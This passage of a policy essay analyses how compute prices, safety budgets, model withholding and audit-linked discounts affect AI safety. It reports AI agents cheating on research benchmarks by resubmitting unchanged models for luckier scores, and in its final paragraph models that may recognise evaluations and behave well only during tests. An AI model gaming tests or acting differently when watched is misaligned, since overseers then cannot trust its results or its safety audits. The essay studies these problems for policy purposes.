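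The rising scores don't give a value for α, however. A record of the best result so far can only go up, and part of the rise is luck, because the agents keep the highest of many noisy scores. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. Larger training sets didn't improve the results. Extra compute helped by letting the agents test more ideas, which only works while tests are quick and cheap.

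Harder problems may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Running 150 tests for three days each instead of half an hour would raise the cost of H200 time from $490 to about $70,000, even with only one chip per test. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability because feedback on alignment is harder to get.

In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for the prospect of using current models to align future ones, but the audit covered only the ten known problems.

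*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, explains why success on benchmarks may not carry over. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people can't easily check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer could then use more compute, get more convincing results and wrongly conclude that its AI had become safer. In the model's terms, the α measured on benchmarks would be higher than the true α.

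The evidence leans toward θ being above the threshold for the most capable models and below it for well-understood problems with quick tests. If so, higher prices would slightly reduce the risks that worry Pachocki most, but this is too uncertain to justify raising prices for that reason.

### How much compute safety research gets

The condition also assumes that developers deliberately decide how much to spend on safety and then spend that amount. Their records suggest that the share they spend on safety is small and hard to determine.

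Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research compute to safety in a sample week in July 2026, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If 6% was typical and applied to all of its R&D compute, safety received about $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026, around 4% of the company's total compute bill. Wang and Soni report that the prospectus gives no figure for safety research and describes the returns on it as unclear.

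In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never came close to receiving that much. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left.

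Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the trouble started. But Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The pledge was worded loosely enough for OpenAI to interpret it in very different ways. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by July 2026. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, so the team repeatedly had to compete for compute with products that had paying customers. A useful pledge would commit a share of current compute, define what counts as safety work and let an outsider check the result.

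OpenAI may now be giving more compute to safety. In an August 2026 interview that Zvi quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he didn't say how much.

Outside researchers have much less compute. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. When it announced the grant, OpenAI acknowledged that such researchers often find it difficult to do work that needs a lot of compute. If the fund spent the whole grant on renting H100s at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, it could run about 310 of them for a year. Those chips would need roughly a third of a megawatt of power, while OpenAI probably has more than 5,000 megawatts.

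A price rise hurts these researchers more than it hurts a frontier developer. They rent at current prices because they have no long contracts, and they earn no extra revenue when demand for AI is strong. A group with $50,000 can run 25 H100s for a month at $2.74 an hour, and half as many if the price doubles. The group could still afford experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, but it couldn't train a model large enough to show whether the results hold at the frontier, and it would depend even more on developers for access to chips. This loss isn't in the model, because all of the model's safety compute belongs to the competitors.

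### Withholding a model lowers the next bid

Safety decisions also affect what a developer can pay for compute. In August 2026, out of caution, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and put its largest planned run on hold. In late September it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Patel cites delays like these as one reason revenue per megawatt might stop growing, which would also stop the growth in leading developers' bids for compute.

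In the earlier example, a developer earned $50 million per megawatt and had $10 million in other costs, so it could pay up to $40 million for another megawatt. If it withholds its best model and earns $30 million per megawatt from its older ones, it can pay only $20 million. At a market price of $25 million, it has to stop expanding, and a less cautious rival can buy the chips.

The bid may fall by less than this if the developer uses the withheld model for its own research. OpenAI's revenue was flat between September and November, which fits Patel's argument but could also be explained by the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2.

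Lower bids would make compute cheaper for everyone else. If caution at the leading developers reduced total demand by 10%, the price would fall by about 10% with a price elasticity of −1, and by 19% with an elasticity of −0.5. Outside safety researchers would benefit. But if θ is above the threshold, cheaper compute would also make the remaining competitors less safe, which would offset some of the benefit of withholding the model.

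Developers therefore have a reason to wait for one another. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that OpenAI's slowdown could put the two leading developers on different release schedules. Anthropic had just concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and ten days later the company released a new Opus model. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. If every leading developer withheld comparable models, none would fall behind the others, though other developers could still catch up.

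### Taxes, subsidies and discounts for passing an audit

A tax on all compute is the policy with the weakest support from the model. It improves safety only if θ is above the threshold, and even then a large tax has a small effect. It also makes safety research more expensive, including research outside the companies. If only one country imposes the tax, it works like a subsidy for developers elsewhere, which can increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Han and others, which found that taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but that only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation.

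Lowering the price of compute only for safety work is more promising, because it helps whether θ is high or low. In the equilibrium example above, halving that price raises each developer's probability of being safe from 90% to 91.2% if θ is 1.5, the same increase as quadrupling the price of all compute. If θ is 0.5, halving it raises the probability to 91.9%, whereas quadrupling the price of all compute lowers the probability.

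Discounting compute for safety research is difficult because developers can use the same chips for capability research. A developer could claim the discount for a project that mostly improves performance, or use discounted chips for safety work it would have done anyway and move its own chips to capability research. Even Anthropic, with full information about its own research, has had trouble classifying work that serves both purposes.

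According to Jensen's summary, changing the price of compute alone is unpromising, but a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is likely to work much better. To get the discount, a developer has to meet the audit's standard, whatever it uses the chips for. The discount must be worth more to the developer than the cost of meeting that standard.

For example, suppose a developer rents 100 megawatts of compute for $14 million per megawatt per year, or $1.4 billion in total, and the standard requires it to monitor 40 megawatts of inference at a 20% overhead. The monitoring takes 8 megawatts. If the developer can rent 8 extra megawatts, they cost $112 million, and a 10% discount, worth $140 million, covers them. If no more chips are available, the developer has to divert 8 megawatts from serving customers and loses $40 million in revenue per megawatt, or $320 million, so the discount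 has to be about 23%. Conditional discounts therefore need to be largest during a shortage, when cloud companies have the least reason to offer them.

A government could pay for the discount, or a large cloud company could include it in a contract. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have enough influence over prices, but they compete with the developers they would be judging, so an independent auditor would have to decide who passes. Anthropic has already said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

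Auditors can't rely on model tests alone. Anthropic warns investors that models may be aware of being evaluated, which limits how well it can assess their safety. A discount based only on test results could reward a company whose model behaves well only during the test. It would be safer to base part of the discount on things an auditor can check in the company's own systems, such as how much of its inference it monitors and how quickly staff respond to alerts.
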